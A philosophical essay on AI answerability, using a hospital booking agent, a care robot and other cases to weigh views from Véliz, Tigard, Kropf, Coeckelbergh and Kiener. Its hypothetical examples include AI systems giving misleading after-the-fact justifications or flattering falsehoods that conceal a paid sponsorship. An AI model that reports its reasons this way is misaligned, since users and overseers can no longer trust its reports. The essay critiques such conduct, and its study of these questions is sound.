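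Purves and his co-authors have a further argument that would separate the two cases. On one account, treating something as a reason involves a belief-like attitude that it counts in favour of the act. On another, the consideration must strike the agent as salient when she thinks about what to do. They hold that artificial intelligence can manifest neither attitude.

Functionalists, who identify mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, would disagree. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) holds that a machine is an agent if people can explain its behaviour by reasons the machine itself offers, even though they can also explain it by causes. The machine must be transparent enough for people to work out its reasons, but it needn't be fully transparent, because humans are often inscrutable too.

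To apply this to the booking agent, one could ask whether it would have left the scan alone if no urgent case had come in, and whether it would have cancelled the ten o'clock scan instead if that one had been routine and this one urgent. If its choices consistently follow the considerations it cites, a functionalist will say that it acts on them, and that "acting on them" means nothing more than this.

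A defender of the strict view can reply that a thermostat's behaviour follows the temperature just as reliably. The cold explains why the heating came on, but the thermostat didn't treat the cold as a reason to heat. The functionalist's best response is that a thermostat tracks one quantity and can't weigh it against anything. A booking agent that runs on a language model might list several considerations before it acts, and change its decision when the patient writes that she has already arranged a day off work. Whether its choice really depends on that weighing is a question for tests of self-reports. If it does, something in the agent plays much the same role as the receptionist's belief that urgent cases come first.

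The third premise is therefore plausible for a booking agent that follows a scoring rule, but doubtful for one that weighs considerations and acts on the result. To exclude the second kind, defenders of the strict view have to say what else taking something as a reason requires. They might say that the consideration has to matter to the agent.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing can matter to a being that doesn't feel. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which gives to charity and betrays its friends just as people do, but never feels empathy, guilt or anything else. She thinks that today's algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform, and that neither can be a moral agent. Her main argument is roughly this:

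1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires understanding what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand this.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but the person's aching arms only trigger an instruction and are not a reason for the robot.

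Véliz admits that she can't prove the third premise, but she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either, and she puts the burden of proof on people who say that algorithms are sentient. The second premise is more open to dispute. Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But people born unable to feel physical pain can surely learn that it is wrong to stand on someone's foot. Véliz could say that they know fear and disappointment, and can extend what they know to physical pain. If understanding can reach that far beyond a person's own experience, though, it is harder to say why it must begin from experience.

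Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, deny that moral agency requires sentience. The political philosopher John Rawls held that a person needs a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good, and they argue that a system without sentience could in principle have both. Semler has also argued that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that current AI agents have Rawls's two capacities, or that future ones will develop them spontaneously. Designers would probably have to build them in, and they would have to remain stable over time. Even on their view, a booking agent that exists only for the length of one text exchange would be a poor candidate.

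Véliz considers the functionalist objection that a machine is a moral agent if it behaves like one. She first replies that machines may never manage this, because they act on proxies for moral reasons rather than on the reasons themselves. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, for example, and then have to add an exception for vaccinating children. This reply has the same weakness as the argument about lists of principles. Her second reply, which she considers more important, is that blaming algorithms will let the people who design and use them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine responsible, but it doesn't bear on whether the machine is a moral agent.

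Feeling matters more to some replies than to others. "I'm sorry" expresses regret, and a program that feels nothing has no regret to express and nothing at stake. Véliz points out that locking a robot in a cell would be a show rather than a punishment, because the robot doesn't value its freedom. But a justification such as "an urgent case needed it" doesn't express a feeling, and a receptionist could say it truthfully on a day when she felt nothing for the patient. Véliz's argument is therefore strongest against a machine's apologies. It works against justifications only if a being must be able to feel to act on someone else's need.

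### A past of one's own

Véliz's objection to algorithms is not that people program them. Genes and culture program humans too, she notes, but a woman with a religious upbringing may feel dissatisfied and change the course of her life. By contrast, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would not be responsible for its actions, because its history would deprive it of autonomy.

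They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came to have her values. In one of his examples, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who has developed her values over many years. Her colleague Beth is more easygoing until their dean has her brainwashed overnight, so that she now has the same values as Ann. The two women may think and behave alike from then on, but Beth's new way of life doesn't seem to be her own doing. Applied to robots, the argument goes as follows:

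1. An agent is responsible for an act only if it is autonomous with respect to the values behind the act.
2. An agent is not autonomous in this way if others gave it those values without going through its own capacity to assess them.
3. Engineers give robots their values in just this way.
4. Therefore, robots are not responsible for their acts, whatever their capacities.

*Beyond Personhood* (2024) draws a similar conclusion from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought that things must matter to an agent in an original sense, meaning that the agent has purposes of its own and isn't just a means to someone else's. Taylor's example was a payroll computer, which is far less capable than today's AI, but the point doesn't depend on capability. If the booking agent fills slots only because the hospital wants them filled, making it ten times better at the job wouldn't give it a purpose of its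 own.

Mele also supplied the material for an objection when he discussed "minutelings", agents who come into existence with adult values and abilities but no past. Suppose a minuteling appears beside someone who has fallen over, considers whether to help, and helps. The minuteling seems to have acted freely and to deserve some credit. If so, responsibility doesn't require a history of forming one's own values.

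This doesn't overturn the judgment about Beth. The dean overrode values she already had and her ability to assess new ones, whereas the minuteling had nothing to override. A robot fresh from the factory looks more like the minuteling. Hakli and Mäkelä could respond that engineers design robots for a purpose, while nobody designed the minuteling for one. But a minuteling designed to be helpful would not obviously deserve less credit if it could still reflect on its values and reject them. Programs that keep learning also complicate the third premise, since nobody at the company chose the booking agent's rule about cancelling two days ahead.

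Even if the argument works, its conclusion is about the kind of responsibility that involves credit and blame. Beth can still say why she now stays late at the office, and she acts on the reasons she gives. People might hesitate to praise or blame her for staying late and still find her answer informative about her judgment. A machine's history is therefore the weakest of the strict view's grounds for claiming that machines can't answer.

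### What the booking agent has told the patient

Someone who holds the strict view can accept that the booking agent is useful. The patient may learn from it that her file contains a mistake, or why the program ranked her scan below another. She can check what it tells her and act on it. But on this view, she has only received information, as she might from a log, and nobody has answered for the cancellation.

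On this view, "Your file said you had asked to cancel" is a fault report, not an excuse. "An urgent case needed it" describes the clinic's calendar and perhaps a good reason to cancel, but it isn't the program's justification for what it did. "I'm sorry" could be the hospital's apology if someone there has authorised the message, as a printed letter could be, but it can't be the program's own. The patient may bargain with the program for a Friday slot, but she would do better to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards it and complain to a person.

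This verdict is right for a booking agent that cancels by a learned rule and then looks up something suitable to say. It is less clearly right for one that weighs the two patients' needs, cancels because of the result and reports that result accurately. That program would still have no regret, and probably no grasp of the patient's authority to demand an explanation. But she would learn from its message which consideration decided the matter, which is a large part of what she would want to hear from the receptionist.

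## The view that machines can answer in a weaker sense

A patient who learns which consideration led to her losing the slot gains something, even if nobody has answered for the cancellation in the full sense. Tigard bases his case for machine answers on gains of this kind. He concedes much to the strict view, since he thinks that true answerability depends on distinctly human capacities and that machines cannot have agency in its fullest sense. But he worries about what happens to people who live among devices they can't question.

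### Losing touch with what happens

The philosopher John Danaher calls the general worry the severance problem. As Tigard presents Danaher's argument, people can live flourishing and meaningful lives only if their own actions are really connected to how their lives and surroundings turn out. Automating technologies, which are now widely available, sever this connection and so undermine people's capacity to live such lives. Danaher is thinking mainly of achievement, which the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines as a difficult process that "culminates competently in a product". He also counts outcomes, such as finishing a marathon. A person who leaves everything difficult to machines therefore achieves little, even if she is very comfortable.

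Tigard traces the idea back to Albert Borgmann, who in 1984 described the "device paradigm", in which people let devices take over burdens such as cooking and repairing their belongings. In exchange, they understand less of the world and engage less with it, and Borgmann thought this brought feelings of loss, sorrow and betrayal. Tigard sees the same thing on a smaller scale with smartphones. People can now press a button instead of knowing their way around, remembering birthdays or going out to buy things.

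Machine learning makes matters worse, because a program may refuse somebody a loan, a job or parole without anyone, even its designers, knowing why. Tigard cites legal and technical experts who warn that even the source code and data may not be enough to predict what a system will do if it updates itself after each decision.

His argument is roughly this:

1. Some devices leave people ignorant of why things happen to them.
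2. This ignorance weakens the connection between what people do and what happens to them, which they need for a flourishing and meaningful life.
3. People's demands for answers are, in most cases, psychologically important and worth satisfying.
4. Devices that could recognise these demands and respond accordingly would satisfy more of them, and would weaken the connection less.
5. Therefore, there is some reason to build this capacity into some devices.

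The step from ignorance to a weaker connection is the least secure. Danaher's problem is that people no longer do things themselves, and an answer only helps them know things. A passenger in a driverless car could have every turn explained and still not be driving. Little about a washing machine needs explaining, but it has still taken over the washing.

Not knowing why a device did something can itself be harmful, though. Tigard points out that interactive devices are supposed to do as people tell them, so someone who can't explain a device's behaviour may suspect that she caused it. The patient might wonder whether she pressed the wrong button in last week's reminder. If she learns that the program cancels scans that patients haven't confirmed, she knows what part she played and can confirm the next one. An answer she can act on can therefore restore some connection between what she does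 and what happens to her. "Your priority score fell below the threshold" wouldn't do this, because it doesn't tell her what she could do differently.

Tigard offers answers as one remedy among several. People could also unplug from their devices now and then, or follow Danaher's suggestion and develop skills and relationships in virtual worlds. Neither would do much for the patient, who didn't choose the booking agent and can't switch it off. This also makes her an awkward case for Tigard, who has in mind robotic assistants and personal AI programs that regularly deal with one user. These are supposed to serve the person who asks, whereas the booking agent serves the hospital.

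### Answers and explanations

Engineers who work on explainable AI try to build systems that give details or reasons to make their functioning easy to understand. This is hard to do for the general public when even developers may not fully understand a diagnostic tool they helped design. Some philosophers have therefore proposed the more modest goal of producing an explanation that is more understandable than the original one. Tigard thinks both approaches still focus mainly on the machine. He starts instead from the person who asks and what would satisfy her on this occasion.

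On his account, an answer can be an explanation but needn't be. Suppose the designers of a driverless car made fuel efficiency its top priority. If the owner asks why the engine cuts out at red lights, or why other cars pull away faster, that fact may be enough. A loan applicant may want to know something more specific, such as whether an irrelevant fact about him counted against him. In other cases an excuse, a justification or a simple acknowledgment will do, as it often does between friends.

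In one of Tigard's two scenarios, a music app plays a record by a band the listener has never heard of, and he loves it. He demands to know why the app recommended it. The app might reply that he has enjoyed similar records before, or that the band's label paid for a sponsorship aimed at people with his tastes. It needn't list the nodes a signal passed through in its network, since the listener has no use for that.

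In the other scenario, an elderly woman notices that the lights in her house have dimmed and asks her robotic assistant why. It replies, "You sleep better when nighttime conditions are initiated at 19:00." She can stop there or ask another question.

The replies about the music state causes. The reply about the lights gives a reason in favour of dimming them, so it has the form of a justification, and it is accurate only if the assistant dimmed them to help her sleep. If the manufacturer sets every assistant to dim the lights at seven to save electricity, her sleep explains the dimming no better than the urgent case in the calendar explained the cancelled scan.

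Tigard mostly leaves open how such a machine would be built. He mentions microphones and cameras to take in the question, a learning program that adapts its replies to the user, and a voice or a screen to deliver them. Programs built on language models can now do most of this in ordinary conversation, so the harder task is to make sure their replies are true.

### Why Tigard wants the device to answer

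Coeckelbergh accepts that only humans can give reasons, so he gives them the job of answering for machines. Tigard gives two reasons why this isn't enough. First, people spend their days with the devices, not with the developers and lawmakers behind them. The woman whose lights have dimmed can't reasonably phone a software company every evening. Second, he sees responsibility as a relation between the agent who acted and the person affected, so those two lose the more significant exchange if someone else answers.

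The point about daily life is good, but it supports only a division of labour in which the device handles routine questions and people remain available for the rest. The point about the relation is weaker because it assumes that the device is the agent in the relation, and Tigard himself writes of "the alleged agent" when he describes such an exchange. If the booking agent can't do its part in a moral relation, the patient loses no moral exchange with it when a member of staff replies instead.

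Being able to answer is also different from owing an answer. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* describes Kiener's answerability as an obligation to explain and justify conduct, and notes that Tigard understands the word slightly differently. Technological answerability is only a capacity. A booking agent could have that capacity in full and owe the patient no answer. Any obligation to see that she gets one would then have to fall on someone else, such as the hospital.

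Tigard's wider work helps explain why he looks to the machine at all. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he had already denied that machines create a special gap in responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his reasoning as a dilemma. If people can trace responsibility for a harm to some human, they can hold that human responsible. If they can't, and machines are not fitting targets of blame either, nobody is a fitting target and the demand for a culprit is a mistake. This leaves room for people to want something from a machine besides a target for blame.

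Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, draws on contemporary theories to show how people might hold AI systems responsible. His mechanisms include sanctions, which he expects to work less well on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. He admits that holding AI systems responsible in this way departs from the robust kind of responsibility that people ascribe to each other.

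In a reply to a critic, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard contrasts two views of what makes someone responsible. One is that it is a set of facts observers can discover about her, and the other is that it depends on how people react to and interact with her. He leans towards the second view and locates responsibility primarily in the human moral community and its practices, which can adapt to newcomers. He still doesn't think AI is close enough to humans in kind to bear the same sorts of responsibility.

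However, practices alone can't settle whether a machine is answerable. People swear at printers, but that doesn't make printers answerable. Tigard seems to agree, because he writes in the paper on severance that our responses to others are sensible only if their targets can hear and understand us and respond appropriately, and whether a machine can understand a demand depends on the machine itself.

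He thinks technological answerability can't precisely resemble the human kind, and probably shouldn't, because closer imitation could deceive people or make them unhealthily dependent. He claims only that people who value direct exchanges of this sort may have a reason to build answerability into some devices, and he expects that some users will find the answers unsatisfying or won't care about severance. That machines don't truly answer is therefore no objection to his view, and a critic would do better to ask whether he has described anything new.

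### A log with good manners

If the hospital published a clear record of everything the booking agent did, the patient could look up her appointment and read that the program cancelled it at 9:12 on Tuesday because it was unconfirmed. If the booking agent's message contains the same information, technological answerability may seem to be just a readable log.

This is roughly right about information, since an honest reply can't contain more about the cancellation than a complete log would. But a log doesn't pick out the entry that matters to this patient or put it in words she understands. If she asked why she lost her slot and the patient at ten o'clock didn't, a good reply would compare the two entries. This help matters, especially to someone who is ill or in a hurry, but a helpful clerk with access to the log could provide it too.

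The clearest difference from a log is that the assistant can change what it does in response. Tigard notes that people who ask for an answer often want things to go differently in future, and he imagines devices that adjust to their users. If the woman tells her assistant that she has visitors until nine, it can turn the lights back up and leave them on the next time she has guests. Asking her question now lets her influence the device, which is close to what Danaher thought automation takes away.

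None of this makes the exchange morally significant, and neither does Tigard's remark about "meaningful interactions". He says that people can retain or even enrich their connection to the world through satisfactory interactions with humans, AI or "completely inanimate objects". A cellist may have this sort of connection with her cello. She knows how it behaves in damp weather, playing it is part of her life, and she would grieve if it were stolen, but she never asks it for reasons. The remark shows that something can enrich a person's life without being a moral agent, which hardly anyone denies. It doesn't show that the booking agent's "I'm sorry" is worth anything as an apology. And because the remark also applies to objects that can't answer, it can't show that answers are what make interactions with machines meaningful.

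### Satisfying answers that are false

If the aim is to satisfy the person who asks, a pleasing falsehood might work better than the truth. Suppose a record label paid for the recommendation, but the app replies that the band suited the listener's excellent taste. He is delighted and asks nothing more. Tigard is open to this objection because he says that satisfying answers are not limited to the precise reasons for which an agent acted, and that asking and answering is sometimes "simply a pragmatic exchange".

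He anticipates the objection that answerable devices could deceive their users and so cut them off further from the world. He replies that the danger is serious, that regulation will be necessary, and that engineers can keep machine responses noticeably different from human ones. That difference would keep the listener from mistaking the app for a person, but the app could still send him a false reply in an obviously mechanical voice.

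Tigard's own argument contains a better reply. He wants answers because ignorance cuts people off from what happens to them, and the flattered listener is still ignorant. The listener is arguably worse off than before, because he has stopped wondering. The sponsorship reply also suggests that Tigard means devices to be truthful, since sponsorship is the sort of fact a music company might prefer to leave out.

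Technological answerability therefore needs a condition that his definition lacks. A device must recognise the demand and respond accordingly, and any claims in its response about the causes of its behaviour must also be true. Being "satisfying" then can't be the test of a good answer, although it may still be a reason to prefer one true answer to another.

### A care robot that gives away a secret

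Kropf supplies something like this missing condition in his account of robots in nursing homes. He starts from seven premises about answerability in general, which he labels P1 to P7:

- P1: People treat an actor as answerable insofar as they are justified in demanding an explanation for its action and the outcome.
- P2: The demand is justified if the action or outcome affects the interests of others.
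- P3: It is also justified if there are good reasons for it in general, such as the need to maintain trust in a care home.
- P4: The explanation concerns the actor's own, subjective reasons.
- P5: This explanation is different from an objective account of how the actor causally contributed to the outcome.
- P6: How far the actor is accountable depends on the moral quality of the explanation.
- P7: The explanation may lead others not to hold the actor accountable at all.

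An explanation has moral quality only if it is sincere and appeals to standards that other people could at least broadly accept. A resident who says that she hurt someone because hurting people is fun may be sincere, but her explanation does not appeal to such standards.

Kropf then imagines an evening discussion among the residents. One of them, Carry, tells funny stories about another resident, Tom, that he had told her in confidence. Tom feels exposed and betrayed, and he is entitled to ask her why she did it. The next day a care robot, NAO, discloses personal information about him in much the same way. Kropf argues that Tom may demand an explanation from NAO too, because the disclosure affects his interests just as much. Anyone who disagrees must give a principled reason for limiting such demands to humans.

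One candidate is that NAO never intended to embarrass anybody. Kropf rejects it with another example, in which a robot bumps into a nurse, Ben, who knocks into a patient and makes her spill hot coffee on herself. Ben intended none of this, but the patient may still ask him to explain. His explanation is how she would find out whether he intended it, so her right to ask can't depend on establishing his intention first.

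This is convincing about Ben, but it doesn't carry over to NAO so easily. Ben regularly forms intentions, but had none that explains the collision. His case shows that people can be answerable for things they didn't intend, which leaves open whether something that never intends anything can be answerable.

A more serious objection is that NAO has no reasons to give. Kropf concedes that, by Smith's standard, a robot's action doesn't reflect a judgment about reasons. But he proposes that its decision structures, the priorities and patterns that people programmed into it or that it learned, are functional equivalents of reasons. They lead the robot to select one action over another, and it can report them when asked. For instance, NAO might have ranked keeping the conversation lively above keeping personal stories private. Tom could learn something from that ranking about why NAO acted as it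 did that he couldn't learn from the wiring of its loudspeaker.

But it is also a causal account. The difference between P4 and P5 is easy to see in a nurse, who has reasons as well as muscles and nerves. In a robot, the two can differ only in how useful they are as levels of description, unless functionalists are right that a structure that functions as a reason is a reason. Kropf relies on functionalism here more than he defends it.

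### Whether Kropf assumes his conclusion

According to premise P1, an actor is answerable if a demand for explanation is justified, which is also the framework's conclusion. Kropf acknowledges that this looks circular, but replies that the premises set out what is already implicit in our practices and are not steps in a proof. On his view, demanding and giving reasons is part of what answerability is, and treating someone as answerable partly consists in regarding her as a suitable person to ask for reasons.

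The reply works well for nurses and residents, because people agree about when to ask them for reasons. It is less helpful with robots, because people disagree about whether the practice applies to them at all. Showing that someone's interests were affected can't settle this. When hail destroys a farmer's crop, his interests suffer, but there is nobody for him to question. Kropf would say that hail isn't an actor. He argues that NAO is one because the disclosure is inconceivable without its contribution, but the damage to the crop is equally inconceivable without the hail.

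He also borrows a more useful test from the philosopher Sofia Jeppsson, under which someone is answerable when it makes sense to ask her why she did what she did. It makes no sense to ask the hail, but it makes some sense to ask NAO, because NAO selects between alternatives and can report what guided the selection. But Jeppsson also holds that an answerable agent must be responsive to reasons, and perhaps to moral ones, so her test can't be used to support the case for robots until somebody settles whether decision structures count as reasons. That case therefore depends mainly on P4, and P1 to P3 add little to it.

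### Answerable but not accountable

Some philosophers argue that robots aren't answerable because they feel no pain, so punishing them would be pointless. Kropf replies that this argument is about accountability. Current care robots aren't accountable, he says, because they feel no remorse and can't meaningfully accept sanctions, but Tom can still ask NAO for an explanation. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Smith's work, which Kropf starts from, because Smith doesn't separate answerability from accountability. Kropf can separate them only by siding with Shoemaker on this point or by using "answerable" in a thinner sense than Smith does. His talk of functional equivalents suggests the latter.

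Kropf is strictest about sincerity. A robot can be sincere in a minimal sense if its outputs reliably reflect its internal processes and aren't shaped by an intention to deceive. Full sincerity, which current robots can't achieve, would also require a robot to reflect on its reasons and endorse them, or to have moral commitments of its own. Kropf concludes that current robots only partly meet the requirement of moral quality, since they follow acceptable moral standards but get these from their designers.

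Minimal sincerity is a valuable standard because it rules out the flattering music app. It is more demanding than Kropf's own examples suggest. He imagines that NAO might respond to Tom with "I'm sorry Tom" or "I didn't mean to make you angry", and he grants that these statements express no genuine remorse. Neither describes any process that led NAO to disclose the secret. NAO would better meet the minimal standard by saying, if it were true, that it repeated the story because other residents had laughed at similar ones and nothing in its records marked this one as private. Tom might find this reply cold, but he could then ask someone to change how NAO handles private stories.

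Kropf also treats the absence of deceptive intentions as fairly easy to secure. Even if he is right, the robot's outputs may not reliably reflect its processes. A person can be wrong about her own motives without lying, and a machine could likewise produce an inaccurate account that nobody designed to mislead.

### The booking agent against the human requirements

The receptionist had to meet five requirements to answer the patient fully. The booking agent meets some of these better than others, depending on what kind of program it is.

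Technological answerability by definition includes recognising a demand for an answer. The booking agent can tell "Why did you do that?" from a question about opening hours, and it may detect that the patient is angry and adjust its tone, as Tigard expects such systems to do. But the receptionist also had to recognise the question as a claim on her. The patient's entitlement to an answer makes no difference to the booking agent, which would reply in the same way to a stranger who had her date of birth.

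A program can do part of what judging reasons involves. If it ranks patients by urgency and waiting time, it can report why this patient lost her slot while the one at ten o'clock kept hers, which is the "instead of" answer that Shoemaker looks for. A program that cancels every unconfirmed scan two days ahead can't give that answer, because it has compared nothing. Ranking the patients is a modest form of judging if Kropf is right about functional equivalents, but the patient receives the comparison she asked for even if he is wrong.

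The two programs differ more in sincerity, though neither is sincere in the full sense. The booking agent fails even Kropf's minimal standard if it cancels by its learned rule and then searches the calendar for an acceptable reason. A program that ranks patients and reports the ranking that decided the matter would meet that standard. The patient can't tell from her phone which program she is dealing with, because both can send "An urgent case needed it".

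The booking agent does best at repair. It can find the patient a new slot within seconds, correct the error in her file and add a note not to cancel again without asking her. On a busy morning, it may do this more reliably than the receptionist. Revising its judgment is harder. The note protects this patient, but the learned rule still applies to everyone else until somebody at the company retrains the program. The program also can't ask for forgiveness in Strawson's sense, because it never had an attitude towards her to repudiate.

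Finally, the booking agent has nothing at stake. It can't lose the patient's trust in a way that matters to it, and if Véliz is right that such programs feel nothing, a bad review or a shutdown would be no hardship to it. The hospital and the company that sold the program do have something to lose, so a patient who wants an answer from someone who will bear the consequences of cancelling her scan will have to ask them.

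## The view that people must answer for machines

If the patient writes to the hospital instead of texting the booking agent, somebody there has to work out what to tell her. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, thinks people should have been answering her question from the start. He assumes that AI systems can act but lack the freedom and consciousness that responsibility traditionally requires, so responsibility for what they do stays with the people who develop and use them. He doesn't defend this assumption, and he leaves open whether it reflects the nature of machines or only a social convention. He is more interested in what developers and users owe, and to whom.

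Philosophers since Aristotle have usually approached responsibility from the agent's side, asking whether she controlled what she did and knew what she was doing. Aristotle listed several things a person might be ignorant of, including the instrument he is using. Coeckelbergh applies this to a judge who keeps someone in prison longer on a program's recommendation. If she has no idea how the program arrived at it, then in a sense she doesn't know what she is doing. She also fails the prisoner, even if the recommendation is good, because he is entitled to ask her why and she can't answer.

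Coeckelbergh concludes that explainable AI is only a means to help people give explanations. The hospital needs to understand its booking agent well enough for a member of staff to tell the patient what she wants to know. This doesn't require full transparency, because people explaining something usually pick out what matters to the person asking rather than give a complete causal history. Coeckelbergh suspected that machines might not understand social life well enough to do the same. That suspicion has less force now that language models can tailor an explanation to the person asking, so the case for human answers has to rest on who owes the explanation, not on who explains better.

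High-frequency trading and some military systems make decisions so fast that by the time anyone can ask why, it is too late to act on the answer. Coeckelbergh therefore thinks society should consider whether to allow such systems at all.

It is less clear what a person could say on a machine's behalf. Suppose a manager reads the log and tells the patient that the program cancels scans that patients haven't confirmed. She is reporting what happened, as an eyewitness would. Nobody at the hospital settled whether to cancel this scan, so on Hieronymi's view nobody there can give the reasons for cancelling it. The manager can give reasons why the hospital let a program cancel scans without asking patients, or why nobody checked what it had learned. People who answer for a machine are therefore answering for their own conduct around it.

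The difficulty is smaller when a person makes the final decision. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that someone who decides on a system's recommendation is responsible for the decision only if an explanation of the recommendation is available to her. A receptionist who approved each cancellation could request an explanation of why the program had picked this scan before deciding whether to cancel it. But the booking agent cancels scans without anyone's approval, so if someone is to answer for a cancellation, it must be on some basis other than having made the decision.

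### The lorry driver

On Kiener's account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she wasn't careless and didn't foresee the harm. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to illustrate agent-regret, the sorrow of a person who wishes his own actions had not contributed to a tragedy, but Kiener uses it to illustrate responsibility. The driver caused the death and, like everyone who drives, was obliged to guard against accidents. The child's family may therefore demand an answer from him, and he owes them one.

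His answer can be short. He might say that he did his best but failed, and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener adds that the family may demand this answer from him even if they already know he took every care. They want to hear it from the man who was driving, so a perfect record of the accident would not replace it.

The word "strict" comes from the law. Under strict liability, a court can convict someone or make her pay compensation whatever her state of mind, even if she proves that she was careful. Proof of care protects Kiener's driver from blame, but he still has to answer.

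Kiener's argument for this starts from a point Gardner made about reasons. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach but doesn't manage it, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or, failing that, apologising. Kiener asks what the next best thing would be for the lorry driver. If the driver called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would show the family disrespect and so harm them a second time. By answering, he recognises that they have a claim on him. Kiener doesn't think this proves that the driver is strictly answerable, but he thinks it is the best explanation of what we expect from him.

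A problem with the two examples is that the father failed to do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver took all the care his obligation required. Kiener admits that he is using "non-conformity" in another sense for the driver, to mean the mismatch between what the driver's precautions were meant to achieve and what happened. It might be simpler to say that the driver also had a reason not to kill anyone and failed to conform to it. Gardner's principle would then apply directly. But everyone has that reason, whether or not they have a driver's obligations, so the second half of Kiener's condition would matter less.

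The philosopher David Enoch explains the driver's situation differently. He thinks that the driver isn't responsible immediately after the accident, but ought to take responsibility by declaring that he does. This also explains what is wrong with walking away. But on Kiener's view, unlike Enoch's, the family is entitled to ask at once, without waiting for the driver to step forward.

Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the driver had no such opportunity when the child appeared. As Baum and colleagues report, Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, since every precaution he took before the accident was a response to the reasons against running someone over. This reply is especially useful in cases involving machines, because the people who build and use them are usually elsewhere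 when the machine acts and often can respond to such reasons only beforehand.

### When the lorry drives itself

Kiener then replaces the driver with software. Engineers wrote the algorithms that control the lorry, testers simulated unusual conditions, and compliance officers checked the software against existing standards. Designers decided how many alerts the user would see, and the user decided how closely to watch the road. Each was obliged in some way to guard against accidents. If the lorry hits a pedestrian, everyone in this group whose work contributed to the collision is answerable for it. Matthias saw a responsibility gap in cases like this because nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, but Kiener finds "responsibility abundance" in them because answering for a harm requires less control than that.

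In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, has designed a car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road. The software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, not half of it. He rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices for everyone when more people share it. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong her obligation to answer is and whom the victims should ask first, but not whether she is answerable.

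The condition excludes some people. If Carol had built a faulty backup system that would have caused the same crash, but Dan's settings caused it first, she would have nothing to answer for. This seems right when the victims ask what happened, although her employer would surely want to question her about the backup.

Kiener recognises that abundance also creates a problem, because it isn't practical to hold dozens of people answerable for every accident, and singling out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust.

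Even if it were practical for everyone who helped develop the lorry to answer for her own part, the pedestrian's family might still not learn why the lorry failed to stop. Suppose the family receives thirty letters, in which each writer honestly describes her work, says that she took care, and expresses sorrow for the death. The letters give the family good reason to think that the writers take the death seriously, but none of the writers was there, and each knows only part of the system. Williams's driver could show that he took the death seriously and also explain how it happened, because he was there and an account of what he did was largely an account of the accident.

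Kiener would reply that answering is different from explaining and doesn't require a detailed report. That is true in the driver's case, where the victims' family can piece together what happened. But the family with thirty letters needs someone to combine them with the technical records. This is hard because, on Coeckelbergh's account, a system involves "many hands" and also "many things", such as sensors, datasets and software that someone may have written years earlier for another purpose. Air accident investigators try to reconstruct who did what and when, and they can do so only if somebody kept records. An organisation that uses such a system therefore has to make its staff available for questions and make sure that one of them could find out the answers.

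Kiener's condition also applies only to harm. Suppose a real emergency took the patient's slot and the delay did her no harm. She may still want to know why she lost the appointment. Kiener can allow this, because he offers his condition as sufficient for answerability, not necessary. But Coeckelbergh's approach covers her case more easily, since it lets her ask for reasons simply because the decision affected her.

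### Volunteering before anything goes wrong

Singling somebody out to answer for a machine would be fairer if she had agreed to it. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for what autonomous military robots do. They called this a "blank check" because the person accepts responsibility before she knows what she will have to answer for. In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023), they extended the proposal to all robots. They argue that it is more just than the alternatives because the person accepts the burden voluntarily and before any harm occurs. They also think it deters harm better, presumably because someone who has accepted responsibility for a robot will want to be sure of it before she switches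 it on.

Kiener has defended a related idea against the objection that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing that she has it. He replies that the volunteer was already strictly answerable, and that by stepping forward she merely allows other people to start with her without treating her unfairly. This is a good reply for a volunteer who helped cause the harm, but it doesn't help with a spokesperson whom the company recently hired to sign documents, because she has done nothing that she could answer for.

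The requirement of high standing also matters because, without it, a hospital could make its newest clerk sign for the booking agent to keep her job. Her signature would hardly be voluntary, and she would have no power to change the program if she distrusted it. The hospital's medical director would be a better choice, since she could refuse to switch the program on.

With the director's signature, the patient would know whom to ask, but the director might know no more than the patient about why the program cancels scans two days ahead. To address this problem, Baum and colleagues propose that a person who sets an AI agent to work should write a "normative agenda" for it beforehand, then inspect what it has done and revise the agenda. The agenda states what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter over to a person.

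An agenda for the booking agent might include the goal of keeping the scanners busy without delaying urgent patients. Under this agenda, the agent might be allowed to move routine scans but not to cancel any scan without offering another date. It might also have to take into account how long a patient has already waited and how far she has to travel, and refer her to a nurse if she reports new symptoms.

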